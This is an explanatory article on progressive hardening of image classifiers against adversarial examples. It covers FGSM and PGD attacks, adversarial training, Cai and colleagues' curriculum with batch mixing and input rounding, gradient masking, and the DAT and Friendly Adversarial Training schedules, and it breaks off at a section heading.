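# Progressive hardening: training classifiers against successively stronger adversarial attacks, and where it fails

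## What is progressive hardening, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Progressive hardening is a way of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that it stays accurate when someone deliberately tries to fool it. Training starts with weak attacks and moves on to stronger ones, either within one run or over several rounds in which an attacker looks for new weaknesses and the defender retrains. It is a variation on adversarial training, where the model trains on full-strength attacks from the start, and is meant to address two well-known faults of that method. The resulting model does worse on ordinary inputs, and training can fail altogether when the attacks are large. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) raised attack strength during training to get better results. The phrase "progressive hardening" came two years later, in the title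 of a preprint by Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020). The paper, later renamed *SAT*, orders attacks by a measure of their difficulty for the network.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the emails. Interest grew greatly about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes a person would barely notice can make deep neural networks misclassify photographs.

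CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 values per image. An attacker might be allowed to change every value by up to 8 levels, so that a value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and call it the perturbation radius, or epsilon (ε). A photograph of a ship altered within this limit still shows a ship, perhaps a slightly grainy one, but a network with ordinary training may well classify it as a frog.

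In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such a small change matters using only a linear model, one whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For the ship, n is 3,072 and ε is 8/255, so the score moves by about 96m, as much as if the attacker took 96 inputs of average weight from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

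A threat model states what an attacker may do, and whether a classifier counts as robust depends on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the ship example, the goal is any wrong answer, the capability is a change of at most 8/255 per value, and the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Security researchers call this last assumption "white-box". It follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the image of the ship with one of a frog.

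An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single value. Other common choices are L2, which limits the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L0, which limits how many pixels change. All of these are crude, because real attackers can also rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over to such cases. They defend the simplified setting by arguing that it is precise enough to work on, and that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

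### How the two basic attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same 2014 paper, applies the linear argument to a neural network:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient, written ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss would change if each of the image's 3,072 values rose a little. Training normally uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update them, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, as plus or minus one, and multiplying by ε moves every image value by the full amount allowed. x′ is the attacked image.

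FGSM takes a single step, so it needs little computation. For logistic regression, which is linear, it finds the most damaging perturbation allowed. For a deep network it is only an approximation, because the direction that raises the loss at x may not raise it eight brightness levels away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, and that several smaller steps work better.

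Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The attack computes a fresh gradient after each step, so its direction can change. Π with the subscript ε is the projection, which moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. The method is called descent, although it climbs the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. The attack starts from either the original image or a random point within the radius.

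Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range with steps left to adjust. A network they trained to resist PGD classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack, though they acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could still exist.

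### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues state the goal of the defender as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, δ is the perturbation the attacker adds to an image. The inner maximum is the attack, and it is taken over every δ that changes no value by more than ε. 𝔼 is an average over images and their labels. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for the weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

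Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training puts an attack such as PGD in its place. The loop goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on every image in the batch.
3. Swap in the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Compute the loss on them and change the weights a little to reduce it.
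5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, using the new weights.

The fifth step makes this different from adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data, because the attack adapts as the model changes. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Step 4 is not obviously valid, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to reduce the outer loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

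Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into training, but their attack was too slow for much experimenting. FGSM made the method practical. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from the direction of the changes. Their network also got slightly better on clean digits, but this benefit disappeared with harder images and stronger attacks.

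### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks, which for image classifiers is usually AutoAttack, a fixed group of four. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the radius can alter the answer.

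Neither of the last two is the number one actually wants, which is the share of images that no permitted change can spoil. Computing that by brute force is hopeless. With 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, the ship has about 10^3,780 permitted variants, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. So researchers close in on the answer from two sides:

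$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}$$

Suppose a model classifies 87 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then finds altered versions of 40 of those that the model gets wrong. Its measured robust accuracy is 47%. True robustness is at most 47%, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 47 images. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) notes that stronger attacks lower this upper bound and bring it closer to the true value. It also shows that the number of steps an attack needs varies widely between images. Against an undefended network on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, PGD needed a median of only three steps per image. Against defended networks, most successful attacks are still short, but some images can take thousands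 of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which images an attack will succeed on.

Now suppose a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, proves 30 of the 47 safe. True robustness is then at least 30%. The other 17 may be vulnerable, or the verifier's limits may be too loose to prove them safe. Attacks can also be used to check the verifier, since an attack that succeeds on a certified image would expose a mistake in the proof or the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes this check, and accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy at every radius tried.

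The same gap exists during training. An attack may not find the worst perturbation, so the loss that adversarial training minimises can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Melis and colleagues explain. Under adversarial training, a model can therefore reach a low loss simply because the attack has become bad at finding its errors. This matters a good deal for any schedule that begins with weak attacks.

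### The two faults

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Its error rate was therefore more than two and a half times as high with adversarial training (12.7% against 4.8%).

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk since, but it has not gone away. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, all tested at 8/255. They averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, 12.0 points above the robust models' average. Some of that gap comes from comparing older or smaller networks with the very best. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, the average gap is 7.6 points, which still seems to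 me too large to ignore for anyone whose users mostly send ordinary images.

Clean accuracy also falls as the training radius grows. *SORA* (2026), a paper on forms of adversarial training that need less compute, includes results for a one-step method with added random noise. The method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% at a training radius of 4/255, about 79% at 8/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

At a large enough radius, the second fault can appear, and the network ends up giving every image the same answer. An attack can't change a constant answer, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a network scores 10% on clean images and 10% under any attack. If it assigns each class a probability of one tenth, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. Early in training, when the network has learned very little, full-strength attacks can push its loss well above 2.3, so ignoring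 the image lowers the loss.

There are two explanations for why this happens, with different implications for hardening. Mądry and colleagues saw the collapse in small networks trained against PGD, although the same networks could learn accurate classifiers from clean images. They attributed it to limited capacity, because separating the classes with a margin around every image takes a more complicated boundary than a small network can represent. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested that both faults arise because training starts with examples that are too difficult, so the network misses better solutions that exist.

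If limited capacity is the whole problem, starting with weaker attacks cannot help, because a schedule that ends at full strength still ends with the same objective and the same network. It can help only when the network is able to represent a good solution that ordinary adversarial training fails to find. Sitawarin and colleagues looked to curriculum learning for a remedy, an established technique in which a model trains on easy cases before hard ones.

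### One run or several rounds

In the first form of progressive hardening, the schedule sits inside a single training run. The loop above stays as it is, except that the attack in step 2 depends on how far training has got. A simple version raises the radius in a straight line and then holds it:

$$\varepsilon_e = \varepsilon_{\max} \cdot \min(1,\; e/E)$$

Here e is the current epoch (one pass through the training data) and E is the length of the warm-up. With a final radius of 8/255 and a warm-up of 80 epochs, the attacker may change each value by up to one level at epoch 10 and up to four at epoch 40. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a ramp for networks that classify points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Without the ramp, training became erratic, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. That fits the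 timing account, though graphs are very different from photographs.

The second form alternates between attacking and retraining over several rounds. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) study patches, coloured squares that make a detector overlook the person carrying one. They first optimise a patch against a fixed detector. Then they retrain the detector on images in which each person has a 25% chance of carrying the patch, optimise a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeat. In some experiments the detector trains only on the newest patches, and in others it trains on all the earlier ones as well.

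Each patch stays the same throughout a retraining phase, 100 epochs in this case, so the detector can learn to recognise that particular patch without becoming robust to patches in general. With a schedule within one run, the attack starts afresh on every batch, so it is harder to memorise.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

Both forms rely on attacks getting stronger, and authors use that word for at least three different things.

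An attacker can strengthen an attack by taking more steps, which searches the same set of permitted images more thoroughly. When Mądry and colleagues went from seven steps to twenty, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. Cai and colleagues built their schedule around adding steps. According to Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, it starts with few PGD steps and adds more once the model has become accurate against the current attack.

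Increasing the radius, by contrast, changes the problem itself. Every image permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so a model's true robustness can only stay level or fall as the radius grows, and a model that is safe at the larger radius is also safe at the smaller one. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can defend against such an attack.

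Finally, "stronger" can mean a new kind of attack, one that searches differently or makes a different type of change. Such attacks may have no order of strength. *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2018) reports tests on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. An undefended network misclassified 75.7% of FGSM examples. After the network was hardened against a different attack, its error rate was 8.4% on that attack but rose to 91.6% on FGSM examples.

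## What happened when attack strength was first raised step by step?

Cai and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training against full-strength PGD to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on test images rose to about 45% and then fell, while its robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They concluded that the network was overfitting to one strong attack, and that it would do better on new images if training started with weaker attacks and built up to that one in stages.

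In their 2018 results, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 69.27%, against 46.18% for their own run of ordinary adversarial training. Nearly all of the gain depended on a separate trick, rounding the colours of every image before classifying it. Sitawarin and colleagues later reported that the method suffers from gradient masking, where a model's gradients steer attacks away from adversarial examples that still exist.

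### The curriculum

The attack at every stage is a version of PGD with k steps, each of which moves a value by ε/k:

$$x^{i+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x^{i} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^{0} = x$$

The attack starts from the original image and clips each pixel value to between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). It doesn't need to project back to the radius, because k steps of size ε/k can't add up to more than ε. With one step the attack is FGSM, and with zero steps it leaves the image unchanged.

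Raising k therefore also makes each step smaller, because the step size is ε/k. At a radius of 8 brightness levels, each step covers 1.14 levels when there are seven steps and 0.08 when there are a hundred. If the gradient for one value has the opposite sign in just one of seven steps, that value ends up 5.7 levels from where it began instead of 8. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point and used larger steps, which left room to correct a wrong one.

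Training goes through lessons numbered from 0 to K. Cai and colleagues set K to 7 for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, and to 10 for the house numbers of SVHN, with a radius of 12/255. The procedure is:

1. In lesson l, train for one epoch against PGD with l steps. Lesson 0 is ordinary training on clean images.
2. On a separate set of validation images, measure the share that the network classifies correctly under every attack from 0 to l steps.
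3. If that share has not risen for ten epochs, go back to the weights that scored best and begin lesson l + 1. Otherwise, repeat lesson l.

With V for the validation set, f for the network and Aᵢ for PGD with i steps, the measure in the second step is:

$$\text{accuracy}_l = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in V : f_\theta(A_i(x)) = y \;\text{ for every } i = 0,\dots,l\}\big|}{|V|}$$

An image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under all l + 1 versions, so the result can be well below the accuracy under any single version.

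*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) argues that this curriculum has no principled rule for when to make the attacks harder. That seems only partly fair. The timing does respond to the network's progress, but someone still has to choose the ten epochs and the final number of steps.

### Forgetting, and the cure for it

As the lessons advanced, the networks lost their resistance to earlier attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on SVHN reached almost 100% accuracy against attacks of six and seven steps by the end of lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy against six steps had dropped below 10%. Cai and colleagues called this catastrophic forgetting.

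Their cure was batch mixing. Instead of attacking every image in a batch with l steps, they divided the batch equally among all strengths from 0 to l. In lesson 7, a batch of 200 images contains 25 clean images, 25 FGSM examples, 25 two-step examples and so on. In terms of the loss, each strength gets an equal weight:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l} \frac{1}{l+1}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta, A_i(x), y\big)\Big]$$

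On SVHN, mixing raised accuracy against all attacks of up to ten steps from 10.72% to 79.02% for the ResNet-50, and from 8.25% to 65.16% for a DenseNet-161, another standard network. On CIFAR-10, where there had been less forgetting, the gains were about 6 and 9 points.

However, "forgetting" is odd if the number of steps measures strength, because a network that nine steps can't fool should rarely be fooled by six. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists a similar reversal, in which one-step attacks beat iterative ones, as a sign of gradient masking. So perhaps the network never became robust in lesson 9 and had only learned to disrupt the particular path that a nine-step attack takes.

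The scores near 100% suggest the same thing, if they refer to test images. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classifies 95.66% of clean SVHN test images correctly, and an attack should not make images easier to classify. One way it could make them easier is by leaking the correct label, because the attacker uses that label to compute the perturbation and the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

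### The headline result

The full method also includes quantisation, which rounds each colour value in a test image to 4 bits before the image enters the network. This leaves 16 possible levels instead of 256.

Cai and colleagues then tested the networks with a wide set of attacks. It included their PGD with every step count from 1 to 10 and with 20, 50 and 100 steps, as well as Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack. They also used black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the real one. An image counted as correct only if every attack on it failed. The paper calls the result "empirical worst-case accuracy", and it is a form of robust accuracy:

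| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.18% | 19.59% | 40.38% |
| Full curriculum method | 65.93% | 69.27% | 75.66% | 74.58% |

Clean accuracy also held up well. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 reached 88.49% and the DenseNet-161 reached 90.36%, 5 to 6 points below the same networks with ordinary training. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Cai and colleagues attribute the small drops to the clean images in the first lesson and in every mixed batch.

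The paper's main SVHN comparison is between the best network under each method, 75.66% against 40.38%. These networks have different architectures, but the gap on DenseNet-161 alone is almost as large. The ResNet-50 that scored 19.59% had almost certainly collapsed and was classifying every image as a 1. Its score was exactly 19.59% with and without rounding, under both weak and strong attacks, and that is also the share of SVHN test images that show the digit 1.

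Cai and colleagues suspected that the ResNet-50 was too small. But when trained with the curriculum and batch mixing, the same architecture kept 79.02% accuracy against all attacks of up to ten steps, so it was capable of much more than a constant answer to the attack it was training against. This is evidence that using full-strength attacks from the start can make training miss solutions that exist. However, the network trained on this gentler schedule was hardly robust, with only 0.43% accuracy under the full set of attacks without rounding.

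### Taking the method apart

The paper's ablation, a test that removes the ingredients one at a time, shows the same thing on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ResNet-50 first and the DenseNet-161 second:

| Training | Attacks of up to 7 steps, no rounding | All attacks, no rounding | All attacks, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.78% / 46.67% | 45.39% / 46.18% | 46.27% / 47.04% |
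| Curriculum only | 67.48% / 63.85% | 41.09% / 41.40% | 62.78% / 61.25% |
| Batch mixing only | not reported | 38.69% / 33.82% | 39.90% / 35.33% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 73.36% / 73.05% | 2.85% / 1.20% | 65.93% / 69.27% |

Networks trained with the curriculum and batch mixing kept about 73% accuracy against attacks no stronger than those used in training. When the test also included longer attacks, accuracy fell to 2.85% and 1.20%. Rounding the inputs then raised these scores by 63 and 68 points, so the headline results depended on rounding.

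The curriculum alone did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN it scored 0.00% and 0.01%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version cuts training time but does not increase robustness. The time saving is plausible because the early lessons need fewer gradient computations. Bai and colleagues count it as a general advantage of such curricula.

Cai and colleagues argue that the order of attacks matters, because their full method, which adds a curriculum to mixing and rounding, beat mixing and rounding alone by 34 points on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-161 and by 3 on the SVHN ResNet-50. Their ablation also compares training with and without the curriculum across two datasets and two networks, with and without mixing. The curriculum raised accuracy in all eight comparisons when the inputs were rounded, but lowered it in all eight when they were not.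 Whether the experiment counts for or against a curriculum therefore depends on whether rounding protects a network or merely disables the attacks.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the curriculum. For the ordinary SVHN network, Cai and colleagues chose the weights that did best on validation images under the full set of attacks, while the curriculum chooses weights by their accuracy up to the current lesson. That could explain some of the gap without rounding, but it's hard to believe it explains a fall from 73% to 1%.

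### Attacks stronger than those in training

The same failure appeared without any curriculum. Cai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 on SVHN with ordinary adversarial training, and it scored 88% against the ten-step PGD used in training, but 9% against 50 steps and 5% against 100. The 40.38% in the table of results comes from an earlier point in the same kind of training, where accuracy was between 40% and 50% under every attack of three or more steps.

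That network would have seemed highly robust to anyone who tested it only against its training attack. Cai and colleagues call this problem "attack generalisation" and admit that a longer curriculum can't solve it. Nobody can train with infinitely many steps, and an attack stronger than K-step PGD may exist for any limit K the defender picks.

This is logically right, but it makes the practical outlook seem worse than it was. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was also tested with more attack steps than it was trained on, and it lost only about four points. Their training attack started from a random point and had more steps than it needed. An attack that always starts from the clean image and has no spare steps to correct its course is probably much easier for a network to evade. The two cases also differ in dataset and radius, so the attack's design may not be the whole explanation.

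### Does rounding protect the network?

Cai and colleagues argue that rounding helps because it leaves the attacker with far fewer distinct images. A strong attack would then often produce the same rounded image as a weak one, and a network trained on the weak attack would already have learned to classify that image correctly.

Weak and strong attacks probably don't coincide just because rounding leaves the attacker few possible images. Rounding erases some small changes but magnifies others. With 16 evenly spaced values, each is 17 brightness levels from the next. An attacker with a radius of 8 can't change a value of 102, since everything from 94 to 110 rounds back to 102. But raising a value of 110 by one level makes it round to 119, and the network sees a jump of 17. Most values still have two possible outcomes, and two choices for each of 3,072 values give roughly 10^925 images, compared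 with 10^3,780 without rounding.

Researchers already knew that rounding fails as a defence on its own. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that rounded its inputs to 3 bits, coarser than the 4 bits used in the curriculum paper. After each step of the attack, they checked whether the rounded image fooled the network, and they repeated the search from many random starting points. They succeeded on every image they tried. The attack needed a larger perturbation, with an average L2 distance of 0.945 instead of 0.214, and it didn't cap the change to any single value, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a limit of 8/255. The curriculum paper, which shares an author, Dawn Song, with the earlier paper, cites this result and claims that rounding becomes useful when combined with adversarial training.

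Athalye and colleagues tested a very similar combination, adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a short row of ones and zeros. Its inventors had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a radius of about 8/255. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47% in their tests. They explain that the network had been trained against a comparatively weak attack and so was not robust to a stronger one.

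Cai and colleagues had themselves noticed a weakness in thermometer encoding. On SVHN, its reported accuracy was 94.77% under white-box attacks but only 48.67% under black-box attacks, although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. They also tested their own method against black-box attacks, which counts in its favour because such attacks don't need gradients through the rounding step. But they list no adaptive attack on the rounding.

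The ablation can't distinguish whether rounding truly reduced strong attacks to the level of weak ones or simply stopped the strong attacks from working. Rounding added less than a point to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 points to the full method, which would be expected in either case.

In a footnote to the 2021 version of *SAT*, Sitawarin and colleagues say they left the method out of their comparisons because they found that it suffers from gradient masking and because its non-differentiable component makes it harder to evaluate. The footnote doesn't give a figure for how far accuracy falls, so the true robustness of the full method remains unclear. The 69.27% should not count as a measure of that robustness, given the 1% to 3% accuracy without rounding and the failure of thermometer encoding.

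### The schedule without the rounding

A fairer test of the schedule itself came from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They compared ordinary adversarial training with a curriculum that gradually adds PGD steps, and they mention no rounding. On a WideResNet, a larger network than the ResNet-50, with a radius of 8/255, they report:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
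|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum of PGD steps | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |

The curriculum raised accuracy against PGD by a quarter of a point, but lowered it by 4.5 points against Carlini and Wagner's attack and by almost 10 points on clean images. On a smaller, eight-layer network, robust accuracy was again about level under the stronger attacks, but clean accuracy rose from 66.31% to 72.40%, so a modest benefit on clean images is possible.

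These tests showed nothing like the original experiment's collapse to 1% or 3%. For the small network, Wang and colleagues trained every method against PGD with a random start and steps of ε/4, so attacks with enough steps had room to correct earlier steps. This suggests that the collapse came from the original experiment's training attack, or from combining that attack with batch mixing, rather than from starting with weak attacks.

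They also dispute the curriculum's assumption that more steps make a stronger attack. Extra steps can overshoot a good adversarial example and end at a weaker one. They measured how close each attacked image came to a local maximum of the loss, and found that images attacked with the same number of steps varied widely. A single stage of the curriculum therefore contained both weak and strong examples.

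## Does measuring difficulty make the schedule work better?

The number of attack steps is a crude measure of difficulty, so between 2019 and 2021 three groups of researchers measured difficulty separately for each image and stopped the attack once the difficulty reached a chosen level. Their schedules usually raised clean accuracy, and at large radii some of them kept networks from collapsing to the same answer for every image. Robust accuracy changed much less, and it fell in several matched comparisons.

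### Scoring how complete an attack is

Wang and colleagues called their method Dynamic Adversarial Training, or DAT. It scores an attacked image by how much further the attack could still raise the loss, judging from the gradient at that point. With x⁰ for the original image, xᵏ for the image after k steps and g for the gradient of the loss at xᵏ, the score is:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

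The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. Each value in the image adds to the score the size of its gradient times its distance from one edge of its permitted range, the edge the gradient points to. That distance is zero for a value already at that edge, ε for one that has not moved, and 2ε for one at the opposite edge. A score of zero means that following the gradient would bring no further gain.

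To check the score, Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with ten-step PGD and sorted the results by score into 20 groups. Groups with lower scores had lower accuracy and higher loss. Loss alone was a less consistent measure because it levelled off at very different values for different images.

They then tracked the score during ordinary adversarial training. At epoch 10 of 120, PGD easily found examples with very low scores, but this became harder later in training. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust, which suggests that full-strength attacks are unnecessary at the start and may do harm.

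DAT turns this into a schedule by stopping the attack on each image once its score falls to a threshold:

$$c_t = \max\big(c_{\max}\,(1 - t/T'),\; 0\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 by epoch 20 and 0.1 by epoch 80, and reaches zero at epoch 100. The length of each attack depends on the image, but the threshold follows a fixed schedule regardless of how well the network is doing.

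A weak attack can also get a low score. If the network classifies an image with great confidence, the gradient can be close to zero all around that image, which makes the score low before the attack has achieved anything. DAT would then stop after one step and train on a barely altered image. Some forms of gradient masking also produce flat gradients, so the score is not a reliable way to distinguish masking from robustness.

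Wang and colleagues also prove that DAT converges approximately, with an error that shrinks as the final threshold shrinks. The proof assumes that the loss has a single rounded peak within the radius around each image, an assumption that real networks need not satisfy.

In their own tests on a WideResNet, DAT scored 48.70% under 20-step PGD and 47.27% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, against 45.8% and 46.8% for ordinary adversarial training. DAT's accuracy on clean images was about two points lower. The figures for ordinary training match those that Mądry and colleagues had published, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap. On the eight-layer network, where they ran both methods themselves, DAT beat ordinary training by 2.4 points under PGD and almost 6 points on clean images.

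DAT's advantage on the large network disappeared under a stronger attack. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained a WideResNet with each method and attacked it with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 45.38% with DAT and 49.72% with ordinary adversarial training.

### Stopping soon after the first mistake

Friendly Adversarial Training, the method in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, measures difficulty by the network's prediction. PGD normally keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies an image, but the friendly version stops a few steps after the first misclassification. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for its full number of steps.

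The argument for stopping the attack early is that a misclassified image counts as one error in robust accuracy, however confident the network was. Raising the loss further doesn't change that count and may make training harder, because the altered image can end up among images of another class, which the paper calls "cross-over mixture". To show this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. The two classes overlapped heavily under 20-step PGD and much less when the attack stopped at the first mistake.

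A parameter τ sets how many extra steps the attack takes after the classifier's first mistake. With τ = 0 the attack stops at that mistake, and with τ equal to the full number of steps it becomes ordinary PGD. Raising τ beyond about 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but no longer improved robust accuracy, so the paper recommends values from 0 to 3.

These attacks get longer automatically as the network becomes more robust. Early in training, one or two steps are often enough to fool it, but later attacks need more. The average number of steps rose throughout training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell. Stopping early also saves computation.

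Even in the last epoch, however, the attack is weaker than full-strength PGD, because it stops just past the boundary between classes on images that the network can't yet defend. With a small τ, Friendly training has a different objective from ordinary adversarial training, and some of its effect may come from that gentler objective rather than from the order of the attacks.

At first this seemed to reduce neither clean accuracy nor robustness. In the paper's tests on a WideResNet, Friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.34% on clean images and 46.13% under 20-step PGD, against 87.30% and 45.80% for ordinary training. Training at 16/255 and testing at 8/255 gave 87.00% and 49.86%. The paper concluded that a classifier can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

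A better-controlled test came from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained the same ResNet-18 with the same settings and changed only the schedule. They tried three timetables for raising τ and three lengths of a simple radius warm-up:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
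| Friendly-style early stopping | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |
| Radius warm-up | 82.64–82.78% | 53.27–53.65% | 48.17–48.48% |

Early stopping raised accuracy on clean images by 3 to 4 points and lowered it under AutoAttack by about 2 to 2.5. Under PGD the loss was less than a point, so anyone who tested with PGD alone would have thought that early stopping barely reduced robustness. The radius warm-up made practically no difference.

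*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that retests models with AutoAttack, provides another independent result: a Friendly model with 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy. Judging by its clean accuracy, this is probably the version that Zhang and colleagues combined with TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against keeping output stable under attack. TRADES without the friendly attack has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, so the two differ by less than half a percentage point on each measure.

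### Limiting how wrong the network can be

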